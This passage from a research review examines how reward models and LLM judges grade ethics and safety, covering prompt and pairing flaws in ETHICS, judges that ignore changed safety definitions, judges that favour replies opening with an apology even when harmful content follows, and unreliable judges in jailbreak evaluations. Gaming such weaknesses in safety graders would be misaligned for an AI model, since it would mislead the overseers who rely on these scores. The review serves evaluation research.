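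The commonsense part had the same problem, and its pairs were also flawed because Ghazaryan and Dönmez had paired neighbouring examples with opposite labels. The short examples in ETHICS come in matching sets, in which one small change makes an action wrong, but the long ones are independent stories from Reddit. As a result, 806 of the 1,560 ordinary commonsense pairs joined two unrelated texts, and the score could reflect any difference between them. They then built 954 proper pairs from the short examples and tested them with the old and new prompts.

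| Reward model | Utilitarianism, old prompt | Utilitarianism, new prompt | Commonsense, proper pairs, old prompt | Commonsense, proper pairs, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM | 41.7% | 69.3% | 39.4% | 99.6% |
| Skywork | 49.7% | 69.8% | 56.8% | 97.6% |
| ArmoRM | 58.5% | 73.1% | 54.0% | 95.9% |
| InternLM2 | 54.4% | 76.8% | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Eurus | 50.6% | 78.7% | 67.5% | 97.4% |

INF-ORM went from worst to best on the commonsense pairs. The improvement came from the new prompt, because fixing the pairs alone had lowered INF-ORM's result from 48.1% to 39.4%. Even with the new prompt, an acceptable story in the long Reddit posts had only a 58% to 66% chance of outscoring an unacceptable one, so long, detailed stories seem to be hard for these models to judge.

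These faults also affect the overall ETHICS accuracy, because the utilitarianism and commonsense parts supply almost half of the 24,920 pairs. Replacing only the utilitarianism results with those from the new prompt would raise INF-ORM's accuracy on the ordinary version of ETHICS from 70% to about 81% and move Eurus from third to second among the five models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez advise against reading differences on these two parts as differences in ethical judgement.

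A low score on labelled data therefore has at least three possible explanations. The reward model may not track the property, the prompt may not call for it, or the two texts may differ in too many other ways. A tester can separate these by rewording the prompt and using pairs that differ in only one respect. In the terms of the testing standards, the original result contained construct-irrelevant variance that came from the test format.

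Asking for "an action that is morally acceptable" makes the ethics test partly a test of following instructions, since the unacceptable action now fails to do what the prompt asked. The 99.6% shows that INF-ORM can tell acceptable from unacceptable actions when the prompt asks for an acceptable one. It does not show that the score can grade the ethics of everyday chatbot replies, because users rarely ask for a morally acceptable answer. A developer could add a moral instruction to every prompt before scoring, but would have to validate that set-up separately.

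### High scores that may be too easy

Moral Stories avoids this problem, since its prompts give no moral instruction, but it may have the opposite fault. Emelin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the moral actions from the immoral ones. It was right 79% to 84% of the time from the action alone, depending on how they divided the data, and 98% or 99% of the time when it also saw the consequence. They explain that the workers who wrote the stories tended to give moral actions happy endings and immoral actions unhappy ones, so the classifier could rely on the mood of the consequence.

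Ghazaryan and Dönmez included the consequences in both replies. A reward model that scores cheerful text more highly could therefore have done well on the test. For example, it could score the reply that ends with Jerry's shiny teeth above the one that ends with his eviction, even if it did not distinguish between his actions. Whether this happened is unknown. Running the same 1,000 pairs without the consequences would be an easy way to check. Until someone does, the 88% to 95% range is better read as an upper estimate of how well these scores track social norms.

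### What a RewardBench score predicts

Developers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark score, so it matters whether that score is related to how well the model grades safety or ethics. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested this on the 24 models in their pool with published RewardBench results, using rank correlations, which equal 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite.

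| Measure | All 24 models | 13 dedicated reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on safety, Moral Stories and ETHICS | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Safety alone | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Avoidance of racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoidance of gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |

The correlation of 0.80 suggests that better reward models are also better at recognising safe and ethical replies. But much of the correlation comes from the difference between dedicated reward models and chatbots trained with DPO. Among the dedicated reward models it drops to 0.48, which could be chance with only 13 models. Only the safety result remains strong, but a quarter of the RewardBench score used here comes from the benchmark's own safety section. The averages also rely on the original ETHICS prompts, because the researchers tested the new ones on only five models.

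Individual exceptions can be large. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.0 on RewardBench, the second-highest in the pool, but only 64.9% on Moral Stories, where the smaller Skywork model scored 91.3%.

The stereotype results came from StereoSet, which gives two continuations of a sentence, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Models ranked higher on RewardBench tended to favour the continuation that contradicted racial stereotypes. For gender, the correlation of −0.37 suggests the reverse, but it is not statistically significant (p = 0.07) and changes sign among dedicated reward models, so the safest reading is that RewardBench rankings are not a useful guide to gender stereotyping. Twelve of the 16 dedicated reward models significantly favoured the gender stereotype, and none significantly favoured its opposite.

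Even the link between higher benchmark scores and less racial stereotyping may come mostly from similarities among models built on the same family of base models. The link disappears within families, so the score doesn't help a developer predict which of two models from one family will better avoid racial stereotypes.

Averaging across groups can hide these patterns. Skywork's overall stereotype score is almost exactly neutral because it tends to favour gender and occupational stereotypes but avoid racial and religious ones, and the two effects offset each other. Prompt format also affected the results. InternLM2 ranked an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, which looked like an excessive aversion to stereotypes, but the share fell to about 13% when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation of the text.

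### Writing the user's values into the prompt

If the wording of a prompt affects what a score tracks, developers might use the prompt to tell a reward model which values to apply. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EVALUESTEER* with two Skywork reward models and four LLM judges. They built 288 imaginary users by combining answers from the World Values Survey, an international poll on subjects such as religion and authority, with preferences about style. Each model was given a user's profile and two replies, and had to choose the reply that suited the user. The full test contained 165,888 such choices.

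With a complete profile, which contained about 200 statements on values, the best scorer chose correctly only about 75% of the time. With just the relevant facts, accuracy exceeded 99%. That figure is high partly because the researchers kept only the conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when given the relevant facts. The gap still suggests that the scorers had trouble picking out the few relevant statements from a complete profile.

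When one reply matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, all six scorers chose the style match more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. The gap was largest, at 47 points, for one of the Skywork reward models. Ghate and colleagues suspected that style might stand out because the relevant value was hard to pick out from a long list, so they repeated the test with four value statements and four style statements. The scorers still favoured style. A developer who reads the score as agreement with a user's values may therefore be measuring tone and length to a considerable extent.

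Without a profile of the user's values, the scorers tended to favour secular replies, such as those that treated God as unimportant. The replies were synthetic and the profiles artificial, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real users. But anyone who uses a scorer off-label without specifying values will get scores that reflect its existing preferences.

### An ethics classifier in text games

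Researchers have also done the reverse and used a model trained on ethics labels to guide behaviour. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) applied a classifier trained on ETHICS to software agents playing 25 text adventure games from the 1980s. In walkthroughs of these games written by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

An agent in these games learns to estimate how many points each action will lead to, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The researchers used the classifier to identify actions that were probably immoral and made the agent less likely to choose them. The agents behaved significantly less immorally and got about as far in the games as they did without the classifier.

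This use was off-label because the classifier had been trained on descriptions of everyday life but had to judge commands in a fantasy world, and because its output steered decisions instead of measuring text. The result is persuasive because the agents were evaluated against independent labels. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelling every morally important event with a severity from 1 to 3. These labels were used only for evaluation, so an agent could not score well merely by exploiting the classifier's mistakes.

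The main measure was the total severity of an agent's harmful acts towards others. An agent that gets stuck early has fewer chances to do harm, so Hendrycks and colleagues also divided this total by the percentage of the game completed. They describe the moral labels as a first attempt and strongly discourage using them in deployed systems. The experiment is good evidence that the classifier's judgements carry over to these games, but much weaker evidence about agents acting in the real world.

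### Separate scorers for helpfulness and safety

To avoid the conflict between helpfulness and safety, developers can train a separate scorer for each, as Meta did for Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues argue that this makes each model's task easier. A single model has to recognise hostile requests as well as good replies, and reward opposite things depending on the request.

DeepSeek also used two reward models for DeepSeek-R1, its 2025 reasoning model. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of replies. The safety model learned from replies to 106,000 prompts, with each reply labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. Labelling single replies avoids the problem of offsets between prompts. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, while the safety model scored the reasoning as well. Each training prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, so each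 reply received only one of the two scores.

Other designs score every reply for both properties and then have to combine the results. A weighted average lets a very helpful reply make up for being dangerous, as in the invented example where a harmful reply outscored a refusal. OpenAI researchers described an alternative in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper on training chatbots to give as much safe help as they can. They multiplied the two scores:

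reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A reply with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however useful it is. A bare refusal may be completely safe but gets little reward because it barely helps. A reply that declines the dangerous part of a request and offers a safe alternative can score well on both.

A separate scorer for one property still needs training data from outside that property. Meta included 10% helpfulness data when training its safety model and found that this especially improved accuracy when both replies were safe. Bianchi and colleagues needed ordinary conversations in the training data to stop their harmfulness model from raising false alarms. Such errors would be particularly damaging under OpenAI's formula, because a safety scorer that wrongly gave a harmless answer a 0 would cancel that answer's entire reward.

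## LLM judges and fine-tuned judges as safety graders: transfer tests

Developers who want a safety score can also prompt an LLM judge with a written safety policy. If the judge applies that policy, the use does not seem off-label, because a general LLM judge has no grading labels and the prompt states the criterion. But the judge may instead apply a notion of safety it learned when its developer trained it to refuse harmful requests. That notion would act as a trained construct, and the judge would be off-label for any policy that differed from it.

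Agreement with human labels rarely shows whether a judge is applying the policy in its prompt. Most safety policies are broadly similar, so a judge that ignored the policy would still agree with most of the labels. A better test is to change the policy and count how many verdicts change.

### Changing the definition of safety

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, ran this test on 13 judges. Ten were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three, Llama Guard 4, Nemotron Safety Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, came from developers who had trained them specifically to judge safety. The team described judging as two steps:

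verdict = g(h(x), s)

Here x is a user's request, and h(x) is the judge's reading of what kind of harm it involves, if any, and how severe that harm is. The policy is s, and g applies it to that reading. A judge can misread the request, or read it correctly and apply the wrong policy.

The main dataset contained 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Annotators had recorded each request's category and severity, so the team could work out the correct verdict under any policy without collecting new ratings. The usual policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate, and generally treated neutral information on these subjects as safe. Variant A classified everything about self-harm as safe and everything about sex as unsafe. Variant B classified any mention of the five subjects as unsafe, including questions about where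 to find resources on self-harm.

The main measure, which the team calls steerability, is the share of verdicts that change when policy s′ replaces policy s:

steerability = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1{f(xᵢ | s′) ≠ f(xᵢ | s)}

N is the number of requests, f is the judge's verdict, and the term in braces is 1 when the two verdicts differ and 0 when they match. On the multilingual requests, the new definitions required changes to more than 15% of verdicts, but judges changed an average of 5%, at most a third of what was required. Removing the definition from the prompt changed accuracy under the usual policy by at most about two percentage points.

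The 5% figure may exaggerate the problem. A judge that had wrongly marked a neutral question about sex as unsafe would not need to change its verdict under variant A, but a count based on the human labels would still include it among the verdicts that should change. Such mistakes were common, since the judges were far from perfect even under the usual policy.

In a further experiment that avoids this difficulty, Alloula and colleagues gave the judges the same requests and definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2". With these neutral labels, judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often on the multilingual requests, although still less often than they should have. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on safe and unsafe items, so guessing would score 50%.

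| Items judged | Usual policy | Variant A, safe/unsafe | Variant A, 1/2 | Variant B, safe/unsafe | Variant B, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual requests | 67.2% | 57.5% | 68.1% | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Replies to those requests | 72.6% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 68.4% | 49.4% |
| English requests with new terms | 66.4% | 62.5% | 64.3% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| Replies to those requests | 65.7% | 66.8% | 69.0% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
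| SORRY-Bench replies | 78.2% | 80.2% | 82.7% | 73.2% | 76.9% |

SORRY-Bench, a public dataset about whether chatbots refuse unsafe requests, needed its own versions of the two variants. With the ordinary safe/unsafe labels, changing the policy lowered accuracy by about three to 13 points in eight of the ten comparisons. It slightly raised accuracy in the other two, including variant A on SORRY-Bench.

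Neutral labels improved accuracy in eight of the ten comparisons. The clearest case is variant A on the multilingual requests, where they restored accuracy to its level under the usual policy. The judges could evidently interpret the requests and apply the new rule, but the word "unsafe" seems to have made them revert to the definition of safety they learned in training. However, the same change lowered variant B's accuracy on the multilingual replies from 68.4% to 49.4%. Renaming the labels is therefore worth trying, but a user would have to check the result.

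The team also tried a rule the judges could not have learned beforehand, under which any mention of a ball sport was unsafe and everything else was safe. Most judges scored above 95% on a set of short texts about sport and other subjects. Llama Guard and Nemotron did much worse, probably because their safety training was so specialised. The team then applied the rule to the multilingual requests. None of these mentioned sport, so all were safe under the rule, even if they were dangerous by ordinary standards. Most judges marked them all as safe, but the Claude models, Nemotron and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, got more than 15% wrong.

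Resistance to a new definition may be deliberate. A company that sells a safety judge has good reason to prevent prompts from making the judge label self-harm content as harmless, which is what variant A instructed it to do. But the same resistance causes errors when someone uses the judge to measure compliance with an unusual policy.

Judges differed in how far they followed new definitions. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least, and judges that adapted to variant A also tended to adapt to variant B. Steerability was not reliably related to accuracy under the usual policy, so a developer can't identify a steerable judge by its agreement with human labels. Alloula and colleagues also cite an earlier test by Weng and colleagues in which some of four judges adapted when a strict policy became more lenient.

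The judges were prompted to give a verdict without explaining it. A judge might follow the policy better if it first worked through it in writing, but the experiment did not test this.

### Learning from information in the prompt

Judges were better at using new facts about a request. Alloula and colleagues collected 194 English requests containing slang or references to events from after July 2024, close to many of the judges' training cutoffs. One request mentioned people telling each other to "learn Chinese", a phrase sports fans use to suggest that a poor player will soon be transferred to China. The researchers gave each judge the requests with and without a short explanation of the unfamiliar term.

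The explanations raised the judges' F1 score by an average of 0.06, or about 10%. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gained 0.09, while Alibaba's Qwen3 did slightly worse. Some smaller models caught up with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when given the explanations. Adding explanations shuffled so that they no longer matched the requests barely changed performance, so the gain came from relevant information rather than the longer prompt.

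Explanations did not consistently help on the multilingual requests, even though about half of those requests depended on local knowledge. The judges may have already known most of the terms. The team used word frequency in a large collection of web text as a rough measure of what the judges had learned in training, and the judges were more likely to change a verdict when a request contained rare words.

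This result is less worrying than the one for definitions. An explanation does not change the correct verdict, so a judge that already interprets the request correctly should give the same answer with or without one. A developer can reasonably use the prompt to tell a judge what a new slang word means. Telling it that content it would label harmful is now acceptable, or the reverse, is much less likely to work.

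### When the prompt leaves safety undefined

Many prompts ask whether a reply is safe without defining "safe", so each judge must use its own definition, and these may differ. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges answer six yes/no questions about replies written by GPT-4o mini. Three hundred replies were to requests for professional advice or automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score or assessing a job applicant, and another 56 were to requests about violence, crime and similar subjects.

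They measured agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement between the judges, and D_e is the disagreement that would result if they gave the same overall mix of answers at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The table shows the results for the English replies, with the raw percentage of matching answers in brackets.

| Question about the reply | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
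|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 (100%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

On the safety of professional advice, the judges agreed 74% of the time, which is no better than chance. Chance agreement was this high because one verdict was much more common than the other. Two judges that each marked 85% of replies as safe at random would agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%, of them. Reporting only the percentage of matching answers would make the judges look far more consistent than they were.

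Much of this disagreement probably came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked most of the advice as unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice at all. The other judges generally marked it as safe. Six judges make 15 pairs, five of which include Haiku, so if Haiku had always dissented and the others had always agreed, the rate of matching answers would have been 67%, not far below the actual 74%. The near-zero alpha may therefore reflect a clear difference over policy more than random error. Without human labels, the study cannot show which policy was better.

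Judges could also rate the same reply differently in different languages. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash marked a Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings, but accepted the English original, which lacked the same warnings. Vishnubhotla and colleagues noticed that this judge was generally better at assessing what a reply contained than at spotting what it left out. This is a serious weakness in a safety judge, because omitting a warning can make advice dangerous.

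The team also had GPT-4o mini rewrite each advice reply in ten ways that were meant to preserve its meaning. Four of the six judges gave matching safety verdicts more than 97% of the time, but Haiku's verdicts matched only 85% of the time and Gemini's 78%. Some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable, because several rewrites made the advice more or less confident, and confident financial advice can be riskier than cautious advice with the same content.

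### Apologies and other irrelevant features

A judge can also respond to features unrelated to any safety policy. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges from 2023 and 2024 on replies to 576 prompts about misinformation, toxicity, self-harm and sexual material. In the simplest test, the judges compared each reply with a copy that began with an apology and a claim that the chatbot could not respond. The rest of the reply was unchanged, including any harmful content, so the correct verdict was a tie.

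Most judges preferred the apologetic copy. The table gives its net win rate (its percentage of wins minus the original's). It also gives results from a more realistic test, in which judges compared replies from two different models and the researchers added the apology to all of one model's replies.

| Judge | Net win rate of the apologetic copy | Change in the model's win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
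| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | +15 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | +13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% | +10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66% | +6 |
| Command R Plus | −2% | +1 |
| Command R | −49% | −8 |

The effect was much smaller when the replies already differed in other ways, but 15 points could easily reverse a comparison between two similar models. This is a particular problem for studies of safety training, which often teaches a chatbot to apologise and refuse. A chatbot that had learned to apologise but still gave the harmful answer could be rated safer than one that gave the same answer directly.

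The order of the replies mattered even more in the realistic test, shifting one model's win rate by up to 29 points. Fake citations usually made a reply look slightly less safe. Longer wording had little effect, although researchers often warn that LLM judges favour long answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant kept the meaning the same when they lengthened a reply, whereas in earlier studies the longer reply may also have been better.

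The judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs. Larger models generally agreed with people more often than smaller ones from the same family, but they were not consistently better at ignoring irrelevant features. Agreement with people alone would therefore have been a poor way to choose a judge. Even with the temperature set to zero, 5.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the test.

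A panel of three judges, chosen partly because two of them had opposite preferences about order, was less sensitive to irrelevant features than most individual judges, but it still favoured apologies and was affected by order. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking narrower questions, such as whether a reply contains misinformation. Results from Vishnubhotla and colleagues give this some support, because judges agreed better on whether a reply refused or explained itself than on whether advice was safe.

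### Fine-tuned judges on safety and toxicity

Fine-tuned judges are trained to measure a particular property, so the objection about prompts applies less easily to them. Researchers disagree about how well they transfer to other properties. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained a family of judges on up to 100,000 pairs of answers scored by GPT-4. They reported that the judges generalised to many unfamiliar tasks, including ToxicChat, a dataset for detecting toxic messages in conversations with chatbots. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested JudgeLM and three other fine-tuned judges and concluded that such training turns a language model into a classifier for one task.

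JudgeLM's main results measure how well it judges the general quality of answers. On new pairs like those in its training data, the smallest version (7 billion parameters) agreed with GPT-4 on 81% of verdicts, and the largest (33 billion) on 89%. On a human-labelled test set from another judge, PandaLM, the two versions scored 65% and 75%, while GPT-4 scored 66%. This is good evidence that JudgeLM can judge general quality outside its own dataset.

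Huang and colleagues tested safety judgments directly with SALAD-Bench, where a judge chooses the safer of two replies. They used ToxicChat to test whether judges could label single texts as toxic.

| Judge | SALAD-Bench accuracy | ToxicChat accuracy | ToxicChat F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.5% | – | – |
| PandaLM-7B | 57.0% | – | – |
| Auto-J-13B | 86.9% | 87.4% | 52.2% |
| Prometheus-7B | – | 77.1% | 58.1% |
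| GPT-3.5 | 95.5% | 95.1% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4 | 98.8% | 94.5% | 82.8% |

JudgeLM misjudged about one safety pair in six, and GPT-4 about one in 80. The fine-tuned judges also scored far below GPT-4 on ToxicChat, especially on F1. Auto-J had higher accuracy than Prometheus there but a lower F1, which suggests that toxic messages were uncommon and that a judge could score well on accuracy while missing many of them. Auto-J and Prometheus produce grades, so Huang and colleagues searched for the cutoff that best separated toxic from harmless texts. If they searched on the test data, the results are better than a user could expect on new data.

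The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Huang and colleagues used ToxicChat only for judges that grade one text at a time, so they did not run JudgeLM on it. They also tested only the smallest version of JudgeLM. They were judging whether a fine-tuned judge could replace GPT-4. A judge can fall well short of that standard and still transfer to some degree. JudgeLM's 82% on safety pairs is far better than guessing.

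JudgeLM was trained on labels of which answer GPT-4 rated better overall, so using it to score safety is off-label. Three papers in the multilingual survey used it to score safety or toxicity without reporting a check. The SALAD-Bench result gives them some support, but it is weak evidence that JudgeLM can judge other kinds of text in other languages.

Huang and colleagues called these judges classifiers for two main reasons, one of which came from training new models on each judge's data. A judge based on the language model Vicuna scored 82.4% on JudgeLM's test, while DeBERTa, a classifier about a twentieth of its size that cannot follow written instructions, scored 81.3%. The two models' predictions also resembled each other much more than they resembled GPT-4's. The larger model's general language ability had therefore added very little.

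Their other reason was that the stated criterion seemed not to affect the judges' verdicts. On ToxicChat, Auto-J and Prometheus did about as well, or better, with their original prompts as with prompts about toxicity. But their results include an exception on SALAD-Bench, where Auto-J picked the safer reply in 71.8% of pairs with its original prompt and 86.9% with one about safety. Auto-J had clearly retained some ability to respond to a new criterion, at least when comparing two replies.

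A fine-tuned judge's confidence can help show when it has gone beyond what it learned. Huang and colleagues measured the average uncertainty of a judge's output as

U = −(1/T) × Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

where T is the number of tokens in the output and pₜ(v) is the probability the judge gives to token v at position t. U is low when the judge strongly favours one token at each step. To isolate the effect of the judge's training, they subtracted the same quantity for the language model from which the judge was made. They then sent the half of the cases with the least confident verdicts to GPT-4. This raised accuracy on SALAD-Bench from 82.8% to 96.4% for JudgeLM and from 72.8% to 93.9% for Auto-J, at half the cost of using GPT-4 for everything. JudgeLM was still wrong on about 8% of the pairs in its more confident half, so high confidence did not guarantee a correct verdict.

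### Newer models and unfamiliar questions

A fine-tuned judge may also become less accurate as the models it evaluates improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from either older, weaker models or newer, stronger ones. Given a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, the judge had to pick the correct one. The questions covered mathematics and general knowledge, so the results apply to safety only by analogy.

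On the mathematics questions, every judge trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers, and nearly all the judges trained on stronger models' answers did worse on weaker models' answers. Stronger models' mistakes may be harder to spot, but that alone cannot explain the drop in both directions. Each group of judges had apparently learned something specific to the kind of answer it had seen. Retraining on newer answers improved accuracy on those answers by up to 7.6 percentage points, usually with little loss of accuracy on the older ones.

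The judges also did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training data. A test that reuses training questions, even with new answers, could make a judge look better than it will be in practice. If safety judges behave the same way, a judge trained on the output of 2023 chatbots needs new validation before anyone uses it on current chatbots, even if the definition of safety has not changed.

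### Judges in tests of a model's safeguards

Safety researchers often use automated judges to measure how well a model's safeguards withstand prompts designed to get around them. The judge labels which replies are harmful, and the researchers report the share of attempts that succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) compared four specialised safety judges, including Llama Guard 3, with human labels in this setting. All four were built to detect harm, so this use differs from their intended use mainly in the kind of text they classify.

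The study examined three ways replies can differ from the text on which developers usually validate such judges. Hostile prompts can produce distorted or unusual replies, different models write in different styles, and some subjects are harder to judge than others. Propaganda, for example, may be subtler than a description of violence. The researchers used 100 harmful requests, with replies from four open-weight models. People rated 6,642 replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted replies rated 3 or higher as harmful.

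On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless replies, the judges' average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. One judge's accuracy on direct, undisguised requests ranged from 45% to 58%, depending on which model had replied. No type of prompt was consistently the hardest, because the effect of prompt type also depended on the model. Changing the cutoff did not help much. The ROC-AUC of one judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 on replies from Llama 3.1 8B.

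These figures describe difficult cases because, to save effort, the researchers asked people to label only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. This removed the many obvious refusals that any judge would get right and raised the share of replies that had misled at least one judge. Accuracy across all replies would almost certainly be higher. But the flagged replies determine the reported success rate, and people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 (about 22%) harmful.

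Many tests count an attempt as successful if the judge flags any one of a large number of replies. False alarms then accumulate, as they did when researchers took the highest of 25 Perspective scores. A method that generates more replies can appear more effective simply because it gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend a correction:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

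Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful. If a test reported a success rate of 80% and only a quarter of the flagged replies were harmful, the corrected rate would be 20%. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after correction. The correction does not account for harmful replies the judge missed, and it needs human labels from the same kind of test because precision varied between models and methods.

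They also recommend collecting several flagged replies to each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged reply had an independent 25% chance of being harmful, the probability that at least one of n was harmful would be 1 − 0.75ⁿ, which is 25% for one reply and 76% for five. But a judge may repeat the same mistake on one request, so five flagged replies would provide less assurance than this.

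Using more judges is not a substitute for human labels. On some requests the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, and their average score was not clearly related to the human ratings.

Another recommendation is to use requests whose replies are easier to judge. Keeping only the 41 requests with the highest accuracy raised the judges' average to 70%. But the researchers selected those requests using the judges' results on the same data, so accuracy on new replies may be lower. The smaller set could also leave out subtle kinds of harm, which would weaken its content validity as a test of safety. The researchers released this set with 971 especially difficult replies for testing future judges.

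### Which judges the evidence covers

The newest frontier model used as a judge in these studies is OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used smaller or older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judges that favoured apologies date from 2023 and 2024. Strong evidence shows that several widely used judges applied their own notion of safety instead of the one in the prompt, but it does not cover the frontier models that the leading labs released during 2026.

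The evidence is mixed on whether newer judges will be easier to steer. GPT-5.2 was one of the most steerable judges, and better models may follow an unusual policy more faithfully. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, also a strong recent model, was among the least steerable. Alloula and colleagues found that general ability was a poor guide to how well a model judged safety. Strengthening a model's safety training may also make the definition of safety it learned harder to override. Alloula and colleagues have released their English requests and test code, so developers can test a changed definition on a newer judge before relying on it to apply their own policy.

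## General-quality judges as benchmark scorers: comparisons and re-scoring

Developers also use LLM judges to rank models on benchmarks of open-ended questions. They trust these rankings because the judges' verdicts largely agree with people's overall preferences. Many take a higher rank as a sign that a model is more accurate, follows instructions better or does less harm. That agreement supports the ranking as a measure of overall preference, but it is weak evidence that a higher-ranked model is better in any of these specific ways.

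Arena-Hard-Auto is a popular benchmark of this kind, with 500 mostly technical questions. A judge, usually a version of GPT-4, compares the tested model's reply to each question with a fixed baseline model's reply. It grades each pair twice on a five-point scale, with the order reversed the second time. A Bradley–Terry model then converts the 1,000 grades into a win rate against the baseline.

### Overall preference and other measures of quality

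In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested whether such win rates reflect safety, knowledge and instruction following. They listed 19 published training methods and found that developers had evaluated eight of them only with LLM judges.

One study compared the results of eight leading models on four benchmarks. LiveBench and HELM mark answers against known correct ones, Chatbot Arena uses human votes, and Arena-Hard-Auto uses an LLM judge.

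| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.40 |

The judge reproduced human votes fairly well, but its scores correlated only moderately with the benchmarks that have correct answers. The paper's abstract says that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures, which is too strong for these figures. The figures are also very uncertain, since with eight models the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. Human votes also had correlations below 0.7 with LiveBench and HELM, so even a judge that copied people perfectly would partly disagree with those benchmarks.

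To find out what drove the verdicts, Feuer and colleagues changed the judge's prompt. The new prompt asked the judge for separate verdicts on five criteria before the overall verdict, and did not say how to weigh the criteria. The table shows how closely models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, averaged over four judges.

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
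| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.88 |
| Safety | 0.73 |
| Conciseness | 0.11 |

These correlations don't show how much weight the judge gave each criterion. The judge gave all the verdicts in one reply, so a good general impression could have raised the style score, just as good style could have raised the overall score. There is some evidence for this effect in 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, where the scores for correctness, completeness and style mostly rose and fell together.

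Safety scores were nearly the same for most models and almost unrelated to scores on the other criteria, possibly because technical questions rarely raise safety issues. This is good evidence that Arena-Hard-Auto cannot rank models by safety, but it does not show that the judge would miss a dangerous reply.

Feuer and colleagues also edited the replies of the top-scoring model and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Making the replies sarcastic cut the score by 96%, and compressing them cut it by 63%. Changing one important fact in each reply, for example by telling the user not to normalise some data, cut it by only 13%.

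Comparing sarcasm with factual errors is not quite fair, because the prompt called for a friendly tone and the sarcastic rewrite changed nearly every sentence, while the factual error changed only one. The penalty for compression is harder to justify. The prompt instructed the judge not to favour longer replies and stated that short ones typically score higher on correctness and conciseness. Compression may have removed useful detail, but the instruction seems to have had little effect on the judge. Adding impressive references to the replies cut the score by about half, so the judge was at least not fooled by that.

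### What happens to the scores after training

Feuer and colleagues provided the most direct evidence by testing models before and after DPO. They combined 19 existing benchmarks with known answers, about 152,000 items in all, into SOS-Bench, which has separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The table shows how many points each score changed for three versions of Llama 3 8B, named after their earlier fine-tuning data.

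| Model | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

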